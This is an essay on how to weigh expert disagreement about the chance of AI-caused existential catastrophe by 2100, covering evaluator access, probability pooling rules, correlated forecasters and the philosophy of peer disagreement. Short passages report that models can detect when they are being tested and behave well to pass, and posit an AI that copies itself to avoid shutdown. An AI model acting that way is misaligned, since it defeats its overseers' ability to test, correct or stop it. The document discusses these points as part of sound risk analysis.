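Private judgment deserves extra weight only if its holder could have learned it from experience. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) as an adversarial collaboration. Kahneman had studied the errors of intuition, and Klein had studied people who use it well, such as firefighters. They agreed that trustworthy intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced nurses can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before blood tests show it, because they have seen many babies and soon find out which ones were ill. People who pick stocks or predict politics decades ahead get no such training. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, since people can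 feel just as sure when these conditions are missing.

AI catastrophe meets neither condition. It has never happened, so nobody, including Hinton and LeCun, has been able to learn which signs precede it or get feedback on a forecast of it. Listeners therefore shouldn't treat a figure like Hubinger's as they would a nurse's hunch that a baby is ill. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

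Kahneman and Klein pointed out that professionals often have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others. Someone who trains models makes predictions about them every week and soon sees the results, so they may have a good sense of what the next model will be able to do. A superforecaster has had feedback on hundreds of questions, so their feeling that a dramatic prediction for next year will fail deserves respect. Their feeling about a new kind of technology at the end of the century deserves less, because they have had no practice with such predictions and the environment may have changed by then.

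Testing models for hidden goals is a harder case. Testers get results quickly, but they learn only about the deception they catch. Coxon told Axios that models can now detect when they are being tested, and that dealing with this is an ordinary part of the work. If a model behaved well because it had detected a test, the tester would conclude that nothing was wrong, and years of such experience could raise a tester's confidence without improving their accuracy.

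### Letting outsiders see the evidence

Confidential facts are the easiest kind of private evidence to make public, and two laboratories have recently let more outsiders see them. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six staff members of the testing organisation METR would have access much like employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish independently within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

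Better access can make the same report worth more. The invented report of an AI system that can copy itself had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8 for a reader who gave an even chance that the testers were unreliable. If that reader learns that the testers had full access and the company couldn't block their conclusions, the chance might fall to 10%, and the ratio would rise:

0.5 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 5.3

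Reassuring reports are also much stronger evidence when the investigators could look where they liked. Finding nothing is weak evidence if they saw only what a company chose to show them.

These arrangements have limits. A redaction can remove the detail a reader most needs, and a delay can keep a result private until after a model's release. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower publishing rights than METR. METR's staff are also at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them, whereas a bank must accept its examiners. Optimists may suspect that people who choose to test AI for dangerous abilities were already worried about it, so evaluators with varied opinions would persuade more readers.

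Even a perfectly trusted report might not bring the camps much closer. The best crux in the 2023 collaboration was about such a report, and it would have closed only about 5% of the gap. Evaluators can publish what they saw in a model's test results, but they can't make a reader find an argument convincing. They also can't examine what Hubinger and Coxon fear most, a superintelligence, because nobody has built one.

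## How an outsider can turn the split into one estimate

For now, an outsider who wants an estimate has to adopt the figure of whichever camp seems better qualified, combine the two camps' figures, or judge the arguments directly. The two groups' medians at the end of the 2023 collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, are a good test of all three approaches because both groups estimated the probability of the same event, existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

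### Following the better-qualified camp

Most people treat medicine this way. They find the best doctor they can and do not average the diagnosis with a neighbour's. The policy works when one source is much more reliable than the other, but the difference has to be large. Suppose two people independently estimate some quantity, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their average squared errors are a and b. The squared error of a simple average of their estimates is then:

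(a + b) / 4

That is smaller than a unless b is more than three times a. So even if you knew which camp was more accurate, averaging in the other one would usually help. Nobody has shown that either AI camp is three times as accurate as the other.

Under this policy, a small change in confidence can also change the estimate greatly. A reader who is 51% confident that the optimists are better qualified would say 0.12%. If one good article lowered that confidence to 49%, the reader would say 20%, which is more than 160 times as high.

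Picking a type of expert may not settle the number. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median chance of 2.13% that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. Samotsvety, a small group of well-regarded forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because a takeover need not kill anyone, but "trust the forecasters" is too vague to give an outsider one estimate.

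### Judging the arguments yourself

Working through the arguments shows what the experts' numbers depend on. It also guards against relying on experts who have all copied one another. But small changes in the reasoning can change the answer.

Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that AI will outdo people at nearly all mental work by 2100, as both camps roughly do. You then give a 30% chance that such AI has dangerous goals, a 30% chance that people fail to correct it in time, and a 30% chance that the failure is existential, each assuming the steps before it:

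0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 2.4%

If you had said 10% for each of the last three steps, you would have got 0.09%, and with 50% you would have got 11%. Few newcomers could explain why they chose 30% over 10% or 50%, yet the estimates those choices produce span most of the gap between the camps.

People can also believe they are judging arguments when they are really trusting whoever made them. In the comments on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post by the AI safety researcher Sam Clarke, one reader suggested that when somebody gives you technical reasons for their AI timeline, you may just be using those reasons as an excuse to defer to them. Clarke admitted to having done this a lot, and an outsider who has read only a couple of articles is surely capable of the same mistake.

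Your own judgment still deserves some weight, since it is another opinion and you know where it came from. But it would be odd for a newcomer to give it more weight than the opinions of people who have spent years on the subject.

### Two ways to combine the camps

Even if you can't tell which camp is better, averaging their probabilities gives you a better expected score than tossing a coin and adopting the winner's figure, whether or not a catastrophe happens. One common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, counting a catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, so lower scores are better. If the catastrophe happens, the coin toss scores 0.819 on average, and averaging the two probabilities scores 0.809. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.020 and 0.010.

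On the 38 tournament questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants' median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, a much bigger difference than the one between superforecasters and experts. But the median did not beat simply extending the current trend, so combining forecasts reduces individual error without removing mistakes that everyone shares.

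Linear pooling is a weighted average of the probabilities. If p₁ is the pessimists' credence, p₂ is the optimists' and w is the weight on the pessimists, then:

pooled probability = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

Log-odds pooling averages the logarithms of the odds:

log(pooled odds) = w × log(odds₁) + (1 − w) × log(odds₂)

With equal weights, this gives the geometric mean of the two odds. The pessimists' odds are 0.25 and the optimists' are about 0.0012, so the pooled odds are √(0.25 × 0.0012), or about 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%.

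| Weight on the pessimists | Linear pooling | Log-odds pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% |

The choice of rule for combining the two camps' estimates changes the answer by a factor of six with equal weights, and by a factor of ten with a 10% weight on the pessimists. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no single strategy works for every occasion, so an outsider has to ask what the two camps' numbers represent.

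### When linear pooling fits

Suppose that one camp has roughly the right model of how AI will develop and the other doesn't, but you can't tell which. The law of total probability then gives:

P(catastrophe) = P(pessimists are right) × 20% + P(optimists are right) × 0.12%

This is linear pooling, and each camp's weight is the chance that its model is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds that log-odds pooling can produce inconsistent probabilities. If exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each, linear pooling gives each event a third. Log-odds pooling gives each about 32.5%, so the total is about 97% when it should be 100%.

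You can scale the numbers up until they add to 100%, as a commenter suggested, but then the answer depends on how you divided up the possibilities. Say the optimists split their 0.12% evenly between AI taking over and people misusing it, while the pessimists give 19% to takeover and 1% to misuse. If you pool each route separately by log odds, the total comes to about 1.4% instead of 1.7%, even though neither camp has changed its forecast. For the AI camps, this is a small problem compared with the sixfold difference between the rules.

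The strongest argument against linear pooling is that it nearly ignores very low probabilities. If the skeptics' median had been 0.0001%, their lowest estimate, instead of 0.12%, the linear pool would have dropped only from 10.06% to 10.00%, while the log-odds pool would have dropped from 1.7% to 0.05%. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example of how ignoring such differences can be a mistake. Ten people estimate the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in 10. The average is about one in 100, which would make the tickets look like a bargain.

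But a tiny probability doesn't always reflect special knowledge. The post gives the example of a coin about to be tossed 20 times. One expert thinks every sequence is equally likely, so gives each about one in a million. Another gives 10% to one particular sequence. Here the expert with the higher probability is the one claiming to know something remarkable about the coin, and may have a good reason.

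Optimists tend to think AI catastrophe is like the lottery, where the low estimate follows from how the world usually works and the high one is a mistake. Pessimists think it is like the coin, because they believe they have noticed something about AI that makes an otherwise unlikely outcome quite likely. An outsider who can't decide between these descriptions is uncertain about which model is right, which favours linear pooling.

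### When log-odds pooling fits

Suppose both camps have looked at the same evidence and each has misread its strength by some factor. The skeptics' odds may be too low and the concerned group's too high. The log-odds pool is midway between them on a log scale, at about 14 times the skeptics' odds and a fourteenth of the concerned group's. If the camps are equally prone to such errors and make them independently, that midpoint is the natural estimate.

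Dietrich and List (2014) give a more formal reason in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. They think linear pooling can be justified as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not as a way to find the truth. When everyone has the same information and differs only in how to interpret it, they prefer geometric pooling, which is the same as log-odds pooling for a yes-or-no question. Geometric pooling gives the same result whether you combine opinions before or after updating on new evidence.

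The invented report that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it would raise the camps' credences from 0.12% to about 1.2% and from 20% to about 71%. Pooling the new figures by log odds gives 14.8%, and so does updating the old pool of 1.7%. Linear pooling of the new figures gives 36%, but updating the old linear pool of 10.1% gives 53%. It seems wrong that the linear estimate depends on whether the outsider pools or updates first.

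The problem goes away if the weights can change. In the example, the report had a 50% chance of appearing if catastrophe was coming and a 5% chance if not, so the pessimists gave it a 14% chance of appearing and the optimists only about 5%. The pessimists predicted it better, so their weight should rise from 50% to about 73%. With the new weights, the linear pool is 53% whichever step comes first. Dietrich and List's objection holds for fixed weights, but an outsider who treats the weights as each group's chance of being right has no reason to keep them fixed.

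### When the experts hold different information

Both rules always give an answer between the two credences, which can be wrong when experts have private evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim, and each end up at 25%. Each expert's evidence divides the odds by three, so together it divides them by nine, and your estimate should be 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, your estimate should be 50%.

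The philosopher Toby Ord has a neater example. Someone shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one each to players A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and tell you that C has a 50% chance of winning. So neither of them has the king, and C is certain to win.

Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling for private information. This method multiplies the experts' evidence together. Applying it to AI requires knowing what both camps would have believed before they had any evidence. If both had started at 50%, the combined estimate would be 0.03%. Starting at 1% would give about 3%, and starting at 0.1% would give 23%. Nobody knows the right starting point, and the camps in the collaboration had spent weeks exchanging arguments, so most of what they knew was no longer private. Multiplicative pooling is therefore a poor choice for them, though it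 would suit two laboratory insiders who had each seen a different secret test.

### What forecasting practice shows

Log-odds pooling has a better record than linear pooling on ordinary questions. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.122 for linear pooling. Ville Satopää and co-authors reached a similar result in 2014 with 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions about geopolitics. One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who looked at a developing situation at different times. Log-odds pooling did better because it gives more influence to extreme forecasts, which tended to come from the experts who looked later and knew more.

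The weights mattered more than the choice of rule. In the Metaculus comparison, both rules gave more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, their errors rose to 0.130 and 0.138, an increase about twice as large as the one from choosing the worse rule.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI catastrophe. All the forecasts in the Metaculus comparison were between 1% and 99%, where the two rules usually give similar answers, so it didn't test anything like pooling 0.12% with 20%. Forecasters on the site had also seen much the same news, and few of them could have had a completely different model of the world. Satopää and co-authors got even better results by pushing the pooled forecast further from 50%, which is called extremizing. That can correct for forecasters who are too cautious, but it treats 50% as the neutral starting point, which is hard to justify when the event is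 the end of civilisation.

The same choice between rules explains why expert surveys have such different means and medians. A mean is a linear pool with equal weights, and a median is often close to a log-odds pool. Five experts who say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60% have a mean of 17%, a median of 5% and a log-odds pool of 4.4%. The person at 60% contributes 12 of the 17 points in the mean, but the median would still be 5% if that person said 99%. The AI researchers whose median was 5% and whose mean was 16.2% were probably spread out in much the same way, with the most worried of them accounting for most of the mean.

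Medians protect against a few careless answers, and unlike log-odds pools, they still work when a respondent answers exactly 0. They work badly when there are two separate groups. If you put all 22 people from the collaboration in order, the median falls between the most worried skeptic, at 2%, and the least worried concerned participant, at 2.4%. It depends on those two people's answers and on the organisers' decision to invite 11 people from each group, even though it looks like a sensible compromise.

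### How many opinions there really are

Counting heads works only if the heads are independent. Suppose n people make errors of the same typical size, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of r. Averaging their answers then reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent answers would:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between experts' errors is r = 0.3, 100 experts are equivalent to 100 / 30.7, or about three, independent ones. Inviting another 900 would hardly help, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/r, or 3.3 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low", and Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, confirm that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

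Economic forecasts give an idea of how large r can be. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) used forecasts from a long-running American survey, from 1968 to 2023, to measure how averaging more forecasters improves accuracy. Nearly all the benefit came from the first five to ten. However many they averaged, the squared error never fell below about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth, or 60% for inflation. In the formula, those limits correspond to correlations of about 0.8 and 0.6, so the survey's 40 or so economists count as fewer than two independent ones. The correlations are high partly because the same events surprise everyone. An unexpected development in AI would do the same, although nobody has measured r for forecasts of catastrophe.

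Suppose a survey includes 90 optimists and 10 pessimists, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 within each camp and none between camps. The optimists then count as about 1.65 independent forecasters and the pessimists as about 1.56, so an outsider weighing the camps against each other should pay little attention to their size. The same reasoning applies to choosing whom to ask next. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* shows that a small panel should consist mostly of the most accurate type of forecaster, but a large one should consist mostly of the type whose members have the least in common. After hearing from five AI safety researchers, you would probably learn more from a historian of technology than from a sixth safety researcher.

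*Deference on AI timelines* describes Clarke's attempt to find out how much people interested in AI safety rely on one another. In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums where the subject is popular said whose views they relied on most when predicting when advanced AI would arrive. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written an influential forecast. Clarke points out in a comment on the paper that people with their own views may have been keener to respond, which could make self-reliance look more common than it is. Clarke also suspects that some of the less prominent people whom respondents named were relying on the prominent ones. One reader admitted that their own view was largely shaped by dates they had heard from Cotra and another well-known forecaster.

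Someone can also borrow a method and still produce their own number. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke asks people to say what their estimates are based on. One of the model answers comes from a person who put their own figures into Cotra's framework after thinking for 30 minutes, without checking its assumptions. If 50 people do this, they will get 50 different dates, but if the framework is biased, all of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. Not everyone defers, though. A commenter on *broad timelines* gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years and said that other experts' opinions did little to lengthen that estimate.

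These posts are about when powerful AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be, but the same people tend to discuss both. A reader of the results from the Summit on Existential Security complained of an echo chamber, because the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas, recommended memos by prominent members of the group, and then polled everyone. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. This answers the complaint about the memos but doesn't address how attendees were chosen.

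Nobody seems to have run a similar survey of the critics. But the skeptics in the collaboration cared most about whether superforecasters would change their minds, which suggests that skeptics rely on one another too. Someone who dismisses the risk because Yann LeCun does is deferring as much as someone who worries because Geoffrey Hinton does.

Chatbots could make these problems worse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately consult one authoritative source. Forecasters who never speak to each other could then make the same mistake, and an outsider who asks a chatbot to check their estimate may be getting the same opinion again.

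### A worked estimate

The question is how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, as the collaboration defines it, by 2100. The opinions are the two camps' medians, 0.12% and 20%. They get equal weight because there is no good evidence that either camp is better at predicting how society will respond or whether alignment methods will work.

The outsider still has to choose a rule for pooling the camps' estimates. The camps seem to have different models of how AI will develop, and that favours linear pooling, which gives 10.1%. But they have also seen much the same evidence, and both may have misjudged its strength. That favours log-odds pooling, which gives 1.7%. An outsider who finds both descriptions equally plausible can average the two results and get about 6%. The choice of rule can move the estimate from about 2% to about 10%.

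The next table changes one choice at a time:

| Choice | Linear | Log-odds | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10.1% | 1.7% | 5.9% |
| 25% weight on the pessimists | 5.1% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 75% weight on the pessimists | 15.0% | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| Skeptics' figure is 0.0001% | 10.0% | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| Tournament's AI experts (3%) added as an equal third group | 7.7% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
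| Your own estimate of 2.4% added, with a 20% weight | 8.5% | 1.8% | 5.2% |
| Tournament medians for extinction (0.38% and 3%) used instead | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The rule for combining the estimates matters most, since it changes the starting estimate by a factor of six. The choice of people comes next. Replacing the collaboration's two groups with the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts cuts the average from 5.9% to 1.4%. A little of that drop comes from the narrower question, because extinction excludes a collapse with survivors, but most of it comes from dropping the 20% estimate, which was given by people the organisers chose because they were worried. The weights matter nearly as much, and raising the pessimists' weight from 25% to 75% almost quadruples the result. Your own estimate makes very little difference unless you give it a lot of weight or it is far outside the camps'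 range.

The two rules almost agree on the tournament's figures, because its groups were closer together. An outsider should therefore decide whose opinions to count before choosing a formula. The tournament's groups are the better starting point for someone who wants the views of typical specialists and forecasters. But both groups underestimated AI progress after 2022, and the most worried experts may have stayed away, which are reasons to go somewhat above 1.4%. The collaboration's groups are better for someone who thinks the main question is which of two worldviews is right. That person can defend 6%, or 10% if they are confident that one of the two is simply correct.

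## How far a member of either camp should move

At the end of the 2023 collaboration, the pessimists' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the optimists' was 0.12%. A pessimist and an optimist who hold these estimates each have reasons for them, and both know that capable people on the other side have heard the same arguments and still disagree. How far should each of them move toward the other's estimate?

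### The case for moving halfway

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, which says you should give the conclusion of anyone you count as a peer the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend are equally good at judging close horse races, but you see Horse A win and your friend sees Horse B win. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you saw correctly, you could be 70% confident in every later disagreement too. After 100 disagreements, you would be over 99.99% sure that you had been right more often than your friend, without checking who won any of the races. Elga calls that absurd and concludes that you should have been 50% confident from the start.

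The participants in the 2023 collaboration could easily have made this mistake. They disagreed about dozens of forecasting questions, none of which had an answer yet. A pessimist who assumed that the skeptics were probably wrong about each one would have counted many errors against them, with only the pessimist's own opinions as evidence.

The equal weight view applies only to peers, so it matters how you decide who counts as a peer. Christensen requires you to judge the other person's reliability independently of the reasoning in dispute. In Elga's version, you ask how likely you would have thought you were to be right in a disagreement with this person, before you worked through the question. If you worked through it years ago, you set that work aside and ask what you would think without it. You can still use what you know about the circumstances. If your friend can't think straight in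 hot weather and the day was hot, you can favour your own answer. Likewise, pessimists and optimists can discount an opponent who spent one evening on the subject or is repeating a podcast, but they can't discount one for giving a number that seems ridiculous.

Perhaps a member of either camp can favour their own estimate when the other camp's seems absurd. Elga considers a restaurant bill where you work out that each person owes $28 and your friend says $280. You can favour your own answer here, because even before the dispute you would have expected that when a friend's answer seems insane to you, the friend is more likely to have made the mistake. To many optimists, a 20% chance of catastrophe seems as absurd as the $280. But Elga adds that if your friend finds your answer just as insane, and such disputes have gone both ways in the past, you should again think that each of you is equally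 likely to be right. Many pessimists find 0.12% just as hard to take seriously, and no dispute about catastrophe has been settled in a way that would show whose sense of the absurd is more reliable.

Under the equal weight view, both should move halfway, but halfway is about 10% if they average their probabilities and about 1.7% if they average their log-odds. Averaging probabilities halves the pessimist's estimate but multiplies the optimist's by 84. *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) finds that several obvious ways of making the view precise don't work. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) adds that with Elga's method, as with linear pooling with fixed weights, the result can depend on whether you update on other evidence before or after accounting for the disagreement.

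Elga doesn't expect the equal weight view to make people give up all their convictions, because in tangled disputes like the one over abortion they rarely count their opponents as peers. If a friend has been wrong often enough about related questions, the friend's disagreement should make you more confident. This exception hardly applies to the AI camps, because they are near peers on the questions that divide them most.

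### Reasons to move less

Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people disagree about. Suppose you and a peer study the same evidence, and you arrive at 20% and your peer at 80%. The equal weight view requires you both to move to 50%, however good or bad the evidence was. Kelly also imagines two people who misread evidence that supports only 30%. One arrives at 70% and the other at 90%, so they both move to 80%. On the equal weight view, 80% is then reasonable, although neither had a good reason for it. Two overconfident members of the same AI camp could reassure each other in the same way.

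Kelly thinks both the original evidence and people's reactions to it should count. In one example, a mathematician finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture, but one colleague after another examines it and declares it unsound. The mathematician should become less sure, even though the proof is valid, because nobody can be certain of having reasoned correctly. A single colleague's doubts shouldn't cancel out evidence as strong as a valid proof, but as more people independently reject the proof, their opinions count for more and eventually outweigh it.

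For the AI camps, Kelly's advice depends on what the evidence really supports. If it supports something near 20%, the pessimist should come down a little and the optimist should go up by much more than half the distance. If it supports something near 0.12%, the pessimist should make the large move and the optimist the small one. That may be a correct account of good reasoning, but it is hard to apply, since both will think the evidence is on their side. They can still ask how strong the evidence is. The argument about AI rests on analogies, trends and long theoretical arguments, none of which resembles a proof, so the opinions of careful people should count for a lot, and neither the pessimist nor the optimist can use Kelly's view as a reason to stay put. Members of a camp have influenced one another too much, though, for each opinion to count separately.

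David Enoch objected in 2010 that equal weight treats people as "truthometers", instruments that give the right answer with a certain frequency. Two thermometers that have been equally accurate deserve equal trust when they disagree. You can see another person this way, but you can't see yourself only this way, because you also have to decide what the readings mean. If you think the evidence shows that Horse A won, then as far as you can tell your friend has made a mistake, which is a small reason to trust your friend less. Enoch argues that you then favour your view because the evidence seems to support it, not because it is yours.

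Critics reply that the disagreement may just as well come from your own mistake. Enoch's argument is also weaker when the opinions are probabilities. A pessimist at 20% thinks there will probably be no catastrophe, in which case the optimist's forecast will score better. So the pessimist can't point to a definite error the way someone who saw Horse A win can. Enoch would let both stay closer to where they started than Elga would, but he doesn't say how much closer, and he doubts that any general theory could.

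Jennifer Lackey thinks how far you should move depends on how well justified your confidence was before you learned of the disagreement. Suppose a colleague you have known for years suddenly denies that 2 + 2 = 4. You were justified in being certain, and you can be surer that you are sober and sincere than that your colleague is. You can therefore keep your belief and conclude that something is wrong with your colleague. But if your confidence was much less justified, Lackey thinks you should move substantially.

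Neither camp passes Lackey's test. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a concerned participant who called their own forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate" and a skeptic who thought long-term forecasts of this kind very unreliable. Optimists may be well justified in some of their premises, such as that killing everyone is hard. But 0.12% is a bet at odds of 832 to 1, and it leaves very little room for being wrong about how AI works. If an optimist grants even a 5% chance that the pessimists have the right model, and that model implies a 20% risk, the optimist's estimate has to be at least:

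0.05 × 20% = 1%

A pessimist who gives the optimists' view the same 5% weight falls only from 20% to 19%. Under Lackey's condition, both should therefore move, and if the disagreement is counted this way, staying at 0.12% is much harder to defend than staying at 20%.

Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. *More hope for conciliationism* reports that conciliationism in general has had a largely negative reception. So people who give equal weight to their peers should have some doubts about doing so. This makes it awkward to insist on moving exactly halfway, though it doesn't refute the view. Someone torn evenly between moving halfway and not moving at all might move a quarter of the way as a rough compromise. Measured in log-odds, that takes the pessimist from 20% to about 6% and the optimist from 0.12% to about 0.5%.

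### How far people actually moved

After the 2022 tournament, Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, called it puzzling that rational forecasters who had incentives to persuade each other did not converge after millions of words of debate. The 2023 collaboration makes it possible to measure how far from equal weight such people are. The measure is the share of the original gap that each side crossed:

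share crossed = change in log-odds / original gap in log-odds

The pessimists' median began at 25% and the optimists' at 0.10%. In natural log-odds, these are −1.10 and −6.91, a gap of 5.81. The pessimists' median then fell by 0.29, and the optimists' rose by 0.18.

| | Start | End | Change in percentage points | Share of gap crossed, in points | Share of gap crossed, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
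| Pessimists | 25% | 20% | 5 | 20% | 5% |
| Optimists | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.02 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Equal weight, for each side | | | | 50% | 50% |

The pessimists moved 250 times as far as the optimists in percentage points, but only about 1.6 times as far in log-odds. The measures differ because evidence multiplies odds, and multiplying a tiny number barely changes it in points. Evidence that halves the odds lowers a 25% estimate by 11 points, to about 14%, but lowers a 0.1% estimate by only a twentieth of a point. Log-odds are therefore better for judging how much weight people gave to the other side's opinion, while percentage points are better for judging how much a change matters in practice, since the expected harm is proportional to the probability.

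Log-odds also have a weakness, because when probabilities are tiny, a large change may reflect only that someone has deleted a zero. The individual forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues published show this. The largest change in percentage points was a pessimist's drop from 60% to 30%. The largest in log-odds, leaving out a corrected typing error, was an optimist's rise from 0.000001% to 0.0001%. The optimist sensibly raised the estimate at once after noticing that any change of mind in the next seven years would almost certainly be upward, but later raised it again with "very little in the way of logic".

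Even so, none of the 22 participants moved halfway to the other side's starting median on the log-odds scale. The pessimist who dropped to 30% covered about 17% of the distance, and the optimist with the zeros covered about 27%. Of the others, only the one who corrected the typing error covered more than a quarter.

Few of these moves had much to do with the other side's opinions. The growing attention to AI reassured some pessimists, and several optimists attributed theirs to further thought or a closer reading of the question. One optimist, who had already lowered their estimate without explanation, doubled it because most other people's were higher, as the equal weight view recommends. They still ended at 0.02%, down from 0.1%. Another optimist went from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly after getting a better sense of how worried Geoffrey Hinton and other developers of the technology were.

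This doesn't prove that the participants were stubborn. Most of them surely knew before the project began that able people disagreed with them. A pessimist whose own reasons supported 50% might already have come down to 25% because of this disagreement. Coming down again would have counted the disagreement twice. The 5% and 3% measure only what eight weeks of contact added.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the failure to persuade was strong evidence against the pessimists, because a long argument that can't move a group of smart people with good forecasting records is probably wrong. The commenter would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had gone up to 1% or 2%. Pessimists should take this seriously, but the tournament had already failed to persuade these skeptics, who probably wouldn't have changed their minds whether the arguments were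 good or bad. If the chance of their not moving was 90% with bad arguments and 70% with good ones (both figures are guesses), that outcome was only 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, times as likely with bad arguments. That would lower a pessimist's estimate from 20% to about 16%.

### The argument over modesty

Outside academic philosophy, people debate the same problem under the name of epistemic modesty. In 2017 Gregory Lewis, a doctor who later worked on preventing biological catastrophes, defended a strong form of it. He argued that when you want to know what is true, you should treat your own opinion as one among many and adopt the combined view of the best-qualified people. A stranger comparing you with an equally informed opponent would see no reason to favour you, so you shouldn't favour yourself. Elga accepts the same conclusion when there are many peers. If 99 peers have judged a question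 independently, your own careful judgment should count for one part in a hundred, as it would if 99 equally good mathematicians did the same sum and all got a different answer from yours.

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked modesty the same year in the book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, and is about as far into the pessimists' camp as anyone. Yudkowsky argues that institutions often get things wrong because nobody who could fix a mistake would gain by fixing it, and that an outsider can sometimes see this. His main example is the Bank of Japan. He sided with economists who thought its monetary policy was far too tight, and when the bank loosened it, the economy improved. He also argues that modesty requires personal judgment, because you have to decide whom to defer to.

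Lewis has a stronger case than Yudkowsky on AI catastrophe. The Bank of Japan is a good example of when to trust your own judgement, but a poor guide to this question, because Yudkowsky could compare the critics' claims with the bank's results within a few years. He also advises people to test their opinions, bet on them and admit it when they lose. That is excellent advice in general, but nobody can follow it for a question about 2100. His point about incentives applies to both camps, since AI companies benefit when people are calm about the risk and safety organisations benefit when people are alarmed.

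Yudkowsky is right, though, that a modest person still has to choose whose opinions to count, and that choice matters here. Under Lewis's rule, members of each camp would count everyone qualified, including the many people between the camps. In practice, they tend to picture a choice between themselves and their opponents. The medians in the 2022 tournament and the large surveys of AI researchers suggest that a fully modest pessimist and a fully modest optimist would reach the same estimate, probably between 1% and 5%.

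After the 2022 tournament, Scott Alexander asked whether someone could look at a poll of top experts and proven forecasters, conducted with good incentives and careful methods, and still disagree. He found the forecasters harder to take seriously after reading their arguments, which he had long thought weak. By Christensen's standard, that reason shouldn't count, because he was judging the forecasters by the reasoning in dispute.

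One reader answered Alexander by comparing pilots with stock pickers. A passenger who thinks the pilot is landing the plane wrongly should keep quiet, because pilots land planes safely every day. Professional stock pickers also know far more than their clients, but their picks do no better than chance, so a client can reasonably ignore them. Forecasting catastrophe decades ahead is closer to picking stocks. But if nobody has shown any skill at it, we have as much reason to doubt those who disagree with the poll, such as the pessimist at 20% and the optimist at 0.12%, as to doubt the poll itself.

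A flaw in how the poll was done would be a better reason to disagree. The participant who suspected that the 10% figures in the background material had anchored others had put the chance of AI extinction at 22%, and wrote that the results hardly affected that estimate. Anchoring is the right kind of reason because anyone could check for it without first deciding how dangerous AI is. Until somebody does, the suspicion justifies staying only somewhat above the median.

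### Keeping two numbers

Much of this conflict goes away if people keep two estimates. Your own-reasons credence is what you would believe from assessing the arguments yourself, before counting anyone else's opinion. Your all-things-considered credence is what you believe after counting other people's opinions as evidence. Lewis drew this distinction in his defence of modesty, and Everett (2015) makes a similar one in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*. In one sense, people who disagree with their peers should suspend belief, because they want to believe whatever is most probably true on all their evidence. In another sense, they should keep their original belief, because they want to rely only on objective evidence and argument, even if that makes them less likely to be right.

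The pessimist could say, "On the arguments alone I'd put the risk at 20%, but counting the people who disagree, I'd say 6%." The pessimist should use the first number in research and debate, so that colleagues can learn how the arguments look to one more person who has studied them, and so that unpopular ideas stay in discussion long enough for someone to test them. Decisions such as which policy to support or what to do for a living should rest on the second number, because a decision should use all the evidence available.

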